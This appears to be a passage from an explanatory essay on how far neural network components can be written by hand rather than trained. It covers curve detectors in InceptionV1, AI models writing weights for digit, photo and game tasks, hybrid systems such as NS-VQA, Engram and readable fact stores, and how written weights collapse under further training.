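They also ran a preliminary experiment inside InceptionV1. Setting the outputs of the trained curve detectors to zero reduced the network's accuracy by 3.3%. They then substituted the outputs of the written detectors, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* reports that this recovered half of the lost accuracy. Neel Nanda's list of open problems in interpretability, *200 COP in MI*, describes the recovery as "(mostly)" complete, but half is the more specific figure.

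The researchers succeeded in writing a readable, working program for a small piece of vision by studying a trained network. But even for a feature as simple as a curve, and after years of study, the handwritten version restored only half of what the trained one contributed, so the rest of perception may be harder to write by hand.

The missing half probably has several causes. The written detectors handled colours and textures poorly, whereas the trained ones respond more strongly to a curve with different colours on its two sides and respond slightly to lines that cross its boundary. Olah and colleagues also found a long tail of small weights whose purpose they didn't know. These may be the visual counterpart of the faint patterns in language.

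The researchers had also missed some curve detectors. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which look for features spread across several units, and found more detectors at angles that had seemed to be missing. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that the whole collection is a fragmented view of one continuous feature, the curve's angle θ. Part of the network's code for the angle depends on 2θ, which is the same for an arch and for a bowl (the arch rotated by a half turn), and this explains why some units respond to both. This is encouraging for anyone trying to write perception by hand, because a single angle is much easier to describe than a long list of detectors, but finding that description took six years of analysis after *Zoom In*.

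### From curves to dogs

A person might guess that a vision system needs to detect curves, but InceptionV1 also contains units that nobody on the project had guessed. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. They seem to help find the outline of an object in front of a blurred background. Olah and colleagues found the units simple and elegant once they understood them, and a competent programmer could presumably write one. The hard part was knowing to write it, which the researchers learned from a network trained by gradient descent.

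Some larger features also look possible to write by hand, at least if detectors for their parts already exist. Olah and colleagues found that the network detects a dog's head by combining eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and a car by combining wheels and windows. Removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals facing right. Given reliable detectors for fur and snouts, a person could combine them with a few lines of code.

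But somebody still has to write the fur detector. Fur has no outline to trace and looks different on a poodle, a wet poodle and a Labrador in shadow. Cammarata and colleagues worked from lines to curves, with a geometric reason for every step. It is hard to see what similar reasons there would be for fur, although a patient study of the trained fur detectors might find some.

Many trained units are also hard to copy because they respond to several different things. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible relations. A person writing a network from scratch could avoid this by giving each meaning its own unit, but the network would be larger, and they would first have to work out the meanings. Olah estimated in 2020 that his team understood about 3,000 of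 InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units well. The share was about 80% in the early layers, so it must have been much lower in the later ones.

Nanda's list includes two questions that follow directly from the curve experiment: how much more performance would be recovered if someone added colour to the hand-written detectors, and whether anyone can write another circuit by hand. For the second, he suggested starting with other early features, which suggests that writing later ones by hand, such as dog-head detectors, still seemed a long way off.

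### Handwritten digits, without seeing any

Language models can now attempt a whole visual task in a single reply. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, the Turing Institute researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to write the weights of a network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of grey images, each showing one digit in 28 by 28 pixels. The network had 784 inputs, two layers of 32 units and ten outputs, so Astra had to supply about 26,500 weights. As in the Breakout experiment, it had one reply and no tools, and it saw no pictures.

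Astra used the same plan in all three runs. The first layer has units that measure ink in rough areas of the image, such as regions, strokes, bars and the insides of loops. The second layer compares those measurements with several versions of each digit that Astra had in effect drawn from memory. For example, ink around the edge with an empty middle is evidence for a 0, and a single upright stroke is evidence for a 1.

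| Method | Accuracy on 10,000 test images |
|---|---|
| Guessing | about 10% |
| Astra's written networks, average of three | 49.6% |
| Comparing each image with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| The same network design, trained on 60,000 images | 96.7% |

The written networks got 74–86% of 0s and 1s right but only 17–23% of 9s. A small change in the loop or the stem can make a 9 look like a 4 or a 7, and Astra had to guess how people's handwriting varies.

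To check that Astra hadn't memorised a digit network, the researchers also asked for one that reads digits turned on their side. A network written for upright digits got only 12% of these right. The new networks averaged 49.4%, almost exactly the original score, and did badly on upright digits. So Astra could turn a general idea of what digits look like into thousands of working weights, written blind, and could adapt them to rotated digits when asked.

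The 82% is the most informative figure in the table. It comes from a cruder method than Astra's, with no units for strokes or loops. The method consists of ten blurry pictures that a computer makes by averaging, a procedure a programmer can write in a few lines. Astra had the better account of what a digit is, but scored 32 points lower than this method, which is based only on measurements of where the ink falls.

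This was one task with three runs, and Astra couldn't test and revise its work. Revision might have closed part of the gap. The experiments with photographs help to separate the two explanations, because in those Claude had pictures to look at.

### Photographs, from pixels and from tokens

Ok and Lee had Claude Opus 5.5 write weights for eight network designs that took raw pixels from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks. Three designs were standard, and the other five were meant to be easy to write weights for, with named filters for colours and edges and a table of scores. In one version of the test, Claude saw no labelled pictures. In the other, it saw 192 from each class, in grids of 64, but could not process them with code or calculate statistics for a class.

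Ok and Lee then replaced the pixels with two kinds of visual "words". For the first, a program cut pictures into patches of 6 by 6 pixels, sorted the patches into 128 groups by similarity, and counted how often each group appeared in each quarter of the image. The second came from DINOv2, an image encoder that Meta had trained on a large collection of unlabelled photographs. DINOv2 turns each patch into a list of numbers that reflects the patch and its surroundings, and Ok and Lee sorted these lists into 256 groups, or tokens.

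| Input | Written, no labels | Written, 192 labelled pictures per class | Trained, 100 labels | Trained, 45,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, eight designs | 22–27% | 21–28% | 22–33% | 49–71% |
| Groups of pixel patches | 19.4% | 29.7% | 31.7% | 58.7% |
| DINOv2 tokens | 96.1% | 96.2% | 95.8% | 98.0% |

Working from raw pixels, all of Claude's networks scored above the 10% expected from guessing, but none did much better than networks trained on just 100 labelled pictures. For sorting news articles, by contrast, Claude's written weights had done about as well as training on thousands of labelled articles. Claude Fable 5.2, a stronger model, reached only 29–30% on the one design it tried, compared with 24–26% for Opus 5.5. Designs that gave Claude named filters for edges and colours didn't solve the problem either.

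The 96.1% at the bottom of the table is weaker evidence for hand-written vision than it appears. For each token, Claude looked at five unlabelled photographs containing it, named the object in each, and counted the names. A token found in four pictures of frogs and one of a deer would count mostly towards "frog". The table built from these counts has 256 rows and ten columns, plus one extra number for each class. Making it takes at most 1,280 judgements about photographs, which a person could finish in under two hours at five seconds each.

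Almost all the visual processing in this system happens before the table is used. DINOv2 had learned to give similar tokens to two frogs in different positions and light. Training on those same tokens needed only 100 labels to match Claude. Claude also used its own trained vision to recognise the frogs. The table is readable and easy to correct, but it counts what Claude saw in pictures, so it is closer to the counted word tables than to a strictly hand-specified component.

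The result does show that little is left to write by hand once a trained encoder has produced units with meanings. The type of encoder matters, because tokens that are good enough to redraw a picture may still not indicate what it shows. Ok and Lee also tried tokens from VQGAN, a network trained to compress pictures and redraw them. Even gradient descent with 10,000 labels reached only 22.7–28.2% accuracy with those tokens.

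### What the writer is missing

The failures on digits and photographs have three possible explanations. Vision may need too many features for a person to write by hand, the features may be too vague to state, or the writer may lack measurements that only data can supply.

The number of features can't explain the digit result. The trained network that scored 96.7% had 64 hidden units, the same number as Astra's, so 64 features can be enough, and ten average images were enough for 82%. On CIFAR-10, Claude's pixel networks ranged from 1,666 weights to more than 200,000 and all scored about the same, so extra weights didn't help when Claude didn't know which features to write. The number of features may matter more for the thousand categories of ImageNet, where InceptionV1 used about 10,000 units, but an AI model can easily write thousands of units, and symmetries such as rotation reduce the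 work further.

Weights are well suited to matters of degree, so they can handle vagueness, which is a more plausible obstacle to writing perception by hand. For example, there is no precise point at which a 4 with a nearly closed top becomes a 9. The hand-written curve detectors respond less and less as a curve turns away from the angle they respond to most, so nobody had to decide exactly where a curve stops counting. The writer does need the right rate of decline, but that is a number someone can measure even if they could never have guessed it.

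This suggests that missing measurements are the main obstacle, at least in the early and middle layers. Cammarata and colleagues could write curve detectors after spending a long time measuring trained ones. Averaging beat Astra because averaging measured the ink. Looking at pictures is a poor substitute for measuring them. On raw pixels, Claude did no better after seeing 1,920 labelled photographs than after seeing none. A person who had leafed through them couldn't report the average blue value in the top left corner either. The labelled pictures seemed to help with the groups of pixel patches, but those scores come from single runs.

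A useful next experiment would let Claude calculate any statistics from the training pictures while still forbidding gradient descent. If Claude came close to the 71% that the best trained pixel network reached, the obstacle would be almost entirely a lack of access to data. If its accuracy stayed near that of average images, the difficulty would be inventing the features between edges and objects, where the hand-designed systems of 2012 were also weakest. Ok and Lee's rules excluded this experiment, and success wouldn't strictly count as hand specification.

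On present evidence, people can write the first layers of a vision system from mathematics and lose only a little accuracy. After studying a trained network, they can also write curve detectors that work about half as well as trained ones. At the final stage, a person or an AI can write the table that turns meaningful tokens into names. The detectors in between, for features such as fur, snouts and wheels, still come from training.

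## Whether written and learned parts work together

People can write the first and last stages of a vision system but not the middle, so a natural plan is to write what they can and train the rest. This plan assumes that a capability divides cleanly into a part to write and a part to learn, and that the two parts still work when joined. Joining the parts caused most of the problems with the compiled arithmetic modules.

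### Learned perception, written reasoning

Kexin Yi and colleagues built one of the cleanest examples in 2018. Their system, NS-VQA, answers questions about CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders. Given "How many metal cubes are left of the red sphere?", it works in three steps:

1. A trained network finds the objects and lists each one's shape, colour, size, material and position.
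2. A second trained network translates the question into a short program: find the red sphere, take the objects to its left, keep the metal ones, keep the cubes, count them.
3. A hand-written interpreter runs the program on the list.

NS-VQA answered 99.8% of the questions correctly. The question translator needed only 270 worked examples before it could improve by trial and error. The researchers could trace a wrong answer to a mistake in either the list or the program.

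This result is weaker support for a clean division than it looks, because CLEVR's design guarantees one. A program generated both the pictures and the questions, so a few attributes describe every object and a small set of operations covers every question. When people wrote their own questions about the same pictures, accuracy fell to about 67%. In another test, the training pictures showed cubes only in certain colours and cylinders only in others, and the researchers then swapped the colours. Accuracy fell to about 64%, because the network had partly learned to recognise shapes by colour. The interpreter still made no mistakes of its own, but the network had given it a wrong list of objects.

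No list of attributes fully describes a photograph. Whether a man on a ladder is about to fall depends on his posture, the angle of the ladder and the ground under it. If the designer's list omits any of these, that information is lost before the reasoning starts.

In 2023, VisProg and ViperGPT had a large language model write a program for each question. The programs called trained vision models, some of which could answer an open question about part of a picture, so the reasoning also relied on learned judgement. Many current models have no boundary between learned perception and hand-written reasoning. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model in which a trained encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers and a language model processes them together with the text. Nobody chose what those numbers stand for. Models like this can still write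 a program when a question needs exact steps, but the program is the trained model's output rather than a fixed part of the design.

### A memory with written addresses

In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) at DeepSeek divide language differently. They start from the fact that much of any text consists of names and stock phrases, which an ordinary transformer rebuilds from their parts each time. For example, at the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales", one model represented only the country in its first two layers and did not represent Diana until the sixth.

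Their module, Engram, looks such phrases up instead:

1. It merges variants of the same word, such as "Apple" and "apple".
2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three, such as "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales".
3. For each sequence, eight fixed formulas calculate row numbers in eight tables. The module joins all the rows it finds into one long list, e.
4. It multiplies e by a matrix W_V and by a number α, called the gate, and adds the result to the residual stream.

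The gate lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the context:

α = σ(h · W_K e / √d),

where h is the model's own list of d numbers at that position and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. (The module first rescales both lists to a standard size.) If the rows don't fit the context, α should be close to 0 and the lookup has little effect. People wrote the formulas for the addresses, and gradient descent set the rows, both matrices and therefore the gate.

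Because the written addresses depend only on the text, a server can calculate them in advance and fetch the table rows they point to while earlier layers are running. When Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion weights in ordinary computer memory instead of on the graphics processor, generation slowed by less than 3%.

They also trained two models of 26.7 billion weights on the same text with the same computation per token. One had Engram tables in place of some of its expert sub-networks.

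| Test | Without Engram | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 50.9% | 55.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| PopQA (facts about obscure people and works) | 19.2% | 19.4% |

The memory helped reasoning more than it helped recall. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the early layers no longer have to rebuild phrases, which leaves more of the network for harder work. The fifth layer of the Engram model most resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the comparison model, which supports this explanation. But the tables can't replace the rest of the network. In the best models from smaller experiments, the tables held 20–25% of the weights that are idle on any given token, and larger shares made predictions worse.

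Switching off the tables shows what the model had learned to use them for. Without them, it kept only 29–44% of its score on tests of factual knowledge, but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the passage contains the answer. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same test on the released V4.1-Flash, which has 196 billion weights in its tables and 552 billion elsewhere. Its PopQA score fell by 36.8 points from about 52%. Its answers were still well formed, but their facts were wrong.

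So facts and language are partly separated in the model. Training produced this separation, since no designer assigned facts to the tables. The loss after removing the tables is weak evidence that a model needs them for its facts, because the matched model without tables stored its facts elsewhere and did almost as well on PopQA.

The gate also gives the trained part a lot of control over a row's effect. Chen and colleagues measured how strongly V4.1-Flash used one row for the phrase "a good" by summing the squared gate values. The total was 57 times larger in "key to a good holiday" than in "there is a good and clear reason". A person who knew exactly what the row contained couldn't predict its effect without knowing how the trained gate would respond. People also can't read the rows, because they are learned numbers that unrelated phrases may share.

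### Facts in a readable store

A language model can also store its facts as text. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) aimed to keep general knowledge in the weights, such as the fact that people are born somewhere, and specific facts in a database, such as Napoleon's birth in Ajaccio.

GPT-4o marked facts such as Napoleon's birthplace in 1,000 documents, and a smaller model trained on these documents marked the rest of a Wikipedia collection. This produced 54.6 million entries of the form (Napoleon, birthplace) → Ajaccio. The training text then contained a lookup before each marked fact. The looked-up values were left out of the training error, so training did not reward the model for memorising "Ajaccio" but did reward it for learning to write the lookup. When the finished model reaches a fact of this kind,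 it writes a query, and a program inserts the value from the most similar entry.

Zhao and colleagues tested this by asking models for short biographies and checking each claim. A model with 382 million weights got 31.9% of its claims right with the database, compared with 14.0% for the same design trained normally. The two performed about the same on general language tasks. Llama 2, with about 18 times as many weights, got 34.0% of its claims right.

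Raeesi and Roed (2026) checked whether the facts had left the weights in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*. In each of 12,228 tests, they deleted a fact from the database and asked the model about it. With lookups off, the model gave the deleted answer only 0.11% of the time. With lookups on, it gave that answer 0.7% of the time with the original database and 13.6% of the time with one the researchers had filled with near-duplicates. For example, after they deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, the model might still find an entry for the seat of the United States government.

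This is the cleanest separation in any of these systems, and it has to be made during training. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that ordinary language models often store the same fact in different weights for different tasks, so an edit that works for one kind of question may fail for another.

But a fact in the store is only useful if the model finds it. Even before any deletion, the model gave the exact answer to only about 46% of Raeesi and Roed's questions on the original database. One cause may be the written query format, which forces every fact into a subject, a relation and a value. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) dropped that format. Its model searches with a list of numbers from its last layer, and the store can hold any short phrase from the text. The new method collected about 240 million entries from the same kind of Wikipedia data, compared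 with 145 million for the earlier method, and the model predicted text better. A version with 360 million weights matched GPT-4o mini on a test of short factual questions.

The queries are no longer readable text, but the entries still are, and each links to its source document, so people can correct them. *Search From the Start* (2026) relaxes the format of the stored knowledge too, by training a language model from the beginning to search for whole passages when it lacks a fact.

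### Vague functions from written descriptions

Program-as-Weights, which Zhang and colleagues built for programming jobs that resist clean rules, has a person write only a description of the job. A description might be "Classify if this email requires immediate attention." One language model restates it more clearly and adds a few examples. A second, which the researchers trained for the purpose, reads both texts and produces an adapter, a set of changes to the weights of a small language model called the interpreter. It builds each matrix in the adapter as a weighted sum of 64 shared matrices,

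A = α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + α₆₄A₆₄,

where training has fixed the matrices and the description determines the α's. This takes a couple of seconds. The interpreter can then sort emails on a laptop without calling a larger model.

Zhang and colleagues trained this compiler on ten million examples that GPT-5.2 generated, covering more than 800 kinds of task. On new tasks from the same source, the results were:

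| Method | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| The interpreter with only the description | 9.8% |
| Python code written by a language model | 35.8% |
| A language model 50 times larger, with only the description | 68.7% |
| Program-as-Weights | 73.8% |

On 1,618 descriptions that users had submitted, Program-as-Weights, with its small interpreter, got 50.7% and the larger model got 51.9%. Users' descriptions are the better test because the compiler had trained on descriptions in GPT-5.2's style. *Compile by Training* (Deng, Nie and Shieber, 2026) describes a follow-up method that trains each adapter for about a minute on examples made by larger models. This method reached 83.6% on cases where the fast compiler had produced no exact matches, but it was scored more leniently, with any answer that had the right meaning counted as correct.

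Both projects use the word "compiler", but unlike Tracr, these compilers add knowledge that the writer left out. The email description doesn't explain what makes a message urgent, so the trained compiler and the interpreter supply nearly all of that knowledge. When Zhang and colleagues filled the descriptions with typos, grammar mistakes and ambiguities, accuracy fell by only 3.7 points. This tolerance is useful, but it means that the system guesses what the writer meant. The description relies on knowledge about emails that is already in the trained models, much as the 200-word summaries from which Claude rebuilt its film review networks relied on what Claude had already learned.

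### Networks written for unpublished games

In each of these systems, gradient descent set the weights and people wrote something around them. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) tested the opposite arrangement, in which an AI writes the weights and training might then improve them. The tests used 20 unpublished games, so the AI writers couldn't have memorised solutions. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has 6 to 12 levels, with tasks such as finding a way through a maze or matching colours within a limited number of moves.

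An AI writer received a game's source code, but not the data for about half of the levels or for half of the visual styles. It had to produce a player for the hidden levels in one of three forms:

- the 57,289 weights of a fixed network, which includes a small block that runs 128 times per move and can trace paths through a maze
- a network of its own design, with all the weights
- an ordinary Python program

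The writers had no tools, and the rules banned any training, fitting or search while constructing the weights. They could revise their work up to three times after seeing how it did on the visible levels. These are the shares of attempts on hidden levels that the four strongest writers' players completed:

| Writer | Fixed network | Own network | Python program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 56% | 90% | 100% |
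| GPT-6.1 Sol | 43% | 84% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | 68% | 97% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 33% | 74% | 98% |

Players that ignored the screen and repeated fixed moves completed at most 4%, so the written networks had captured something about the games. In one maze game, Lehmann switched off the part that the writer had described as spreading outwards through the maze, and success fell from 97% to zero.

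The fixed networks completed 89% of attempts on easy games, 40% on medium ones, 27% on hard ones and none on the single very hard one, while the Python programs stayed above 95% throughout. So the writers usually understood the rules but had trouble fitting them into the fixed network.

Their own designs were already close to programs. About 93% of the weights were exactly zero, and 90% of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. Python-style programs under similar limits on loops and computation still did better, at 91% against 79%, and ordinary Python players ran about 45 times faster on a single processor thread. For a task like this, an ordinary program is the better choice.

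The written networks did generalize better than a network trained on a few examples. When Lehmann trained the fixed network on the visible levels, it completed 95% of those but at most 11% of the hidden ones. Changing only the visual style cut its success on familiar levels from 92% to 13%, but lowered the written networks' success by at most 8 points. The comparison favors writing, because the writers read the rules while the trained network saw only 15 to 30 starting positions per game. When Lehmann also trained the network on the hidden levels, it completed 90% of them. The network could therefore represent a good solution, but the visible levels didn't contain enough information to find it.

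### What further training does to written weights

A hybrid would be more attractive if people could write a rough solution and let training refine it. Lehmann took networks that three of the writers had made for six games and continued with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Average success on hidden levels went from 50% to 1%. Most of the damage came almost immediately, as a closer look at 18 of the networks showed:

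| Change to the written weights | Success on hidden levels |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Random noise, a ten-millionth of the weights' typical size | 31% |
| Random noise, a ten-thousandth of their typical size | 5% |
| PPO's first 16,000 steps | 4% |
| A random change as large as PPO's | 6% |

A random change did as much harm as PPO, so the direction of PPO's changes can't be the main problem. The written networks are extremely sensitive to small changes in their weights. At the lowest noise level, most of the harm came from weights that should have been exactly zero. A written network has tens of thousands of these, and noise turns each into a weak, unintended connection. Running the same block 128 times per move probably makes the errors grow.

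Lehmann then asked for weights that could tolerate noise. Astra and Sol wrote networks that kept most of their success with about 10,000 times as much noise as before. But PPO's first update to these networks was also 10 to 100 times larger, and their success still collapsed. Allowing PPO to change only the nonzero weights left 8–10% success. A simpler method with much smaller steps did less damage, leaving 22–25%, but still didn't improve the networks.

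Training the writers' designs from scratch didn't work either. Astra's networks completed 89% of attempts with Astra's weights, but the same designs completed 1% after training from random weights. In nearly half of the randomly initialized networks, almost all the weights had zero gradient at the start of training.

These results count against using written weights as a starting point for training, but they don't apply to every hybrid. Only three or four of the six games had written networks that worked before training. The games are also a poor test of combining writing with reinforcement learning because a level is either completed or not, although the networks still collapsed when Lehmann added a reward for getting closer to a solution. He didn't try fine-tuning on examples of good play, and he used the PPO settings for training from scratch. The games also have exact rules for drawing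 every object, which photographs don't. He found the same pattern of zeros and small whole numbers in 21 written networks for language tasks, so those may be fragile too, but he didn't train them further.

Designers can avoid the problem by keeping the written part fixed and training only what surrounds it. Engram does this with its address formulas, as Yi and colleagues did with their interpreter. But a fixed part can't improve, and the trained part may learn to use it badly or not at all.

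### How much of a hybrid is specified

Weight count is a poor measure of how much of a system is hand-written. By that measure, the hand-written share is often almost zero, as with Sah's arithmetic modules. Engram's tables make up about a quarter of V4.1-Flash, but people wrote only the rule for finding a row. A rule that blocks any bank transfer above $1,000 takes one line of code, and it holds no matter how large the trained model requesting the transfer is.

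Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trained part of a system calls a perfect calculator on 98% of the occasions when it should, passes on the right numbers 98% of the time, and uses the result correctly 98% of the time. If these rates are independent, all three steps succeed in 0.98³, or about 94%, of cases. The calculator already makes no errors, so only improving the trained part can raise that figure. Likewise, a proof about the written part covers only what happens after it receives its input. Sceptics can fairly say that training still determines the choices people most want to specify, such as when to calculate and what a message means.

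Defenders reasonably reply that even a conditional guarantee makes a system easier to check and repair than an ordinary trained model. If a model with a readable store gives the wrong birthplace for Napoleon, an engineer can see whether the entry was wrong or the model retrieved the wrong one, and can correct a bad entry without retraining. The model can then reason with the correction. In *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), researchers replaced the facts behind hundreds of questions with false ones, and their model used the new facts in multi-step reasoning.

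In the arithmetic modules and Engram, trained weights determine how much the written part matters, but the written part can also control how the learned part is used. For example, an ordinary program could call a Program-as-Weights function to judge whether an email is urgent, accept only "urgent" or "not urgent" as an answer, and then either notify someone or do nothing. The function may misjudge an email, but it can never delete one, and nobody needs to understand its weights to be sure of that.

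Such guarantees cover only what the written part can check. A program can compare a transfer with a limit, but to tell whether a message is insulting it has to use a trained model, which will make some mistakes. Stricter written formats also tend to reduce performance. NS-VQA's fixed list of attributes worked for CLEVR but not for photographs, and the readable store worked better once Feldman and colleagues let the model learn its own queries.
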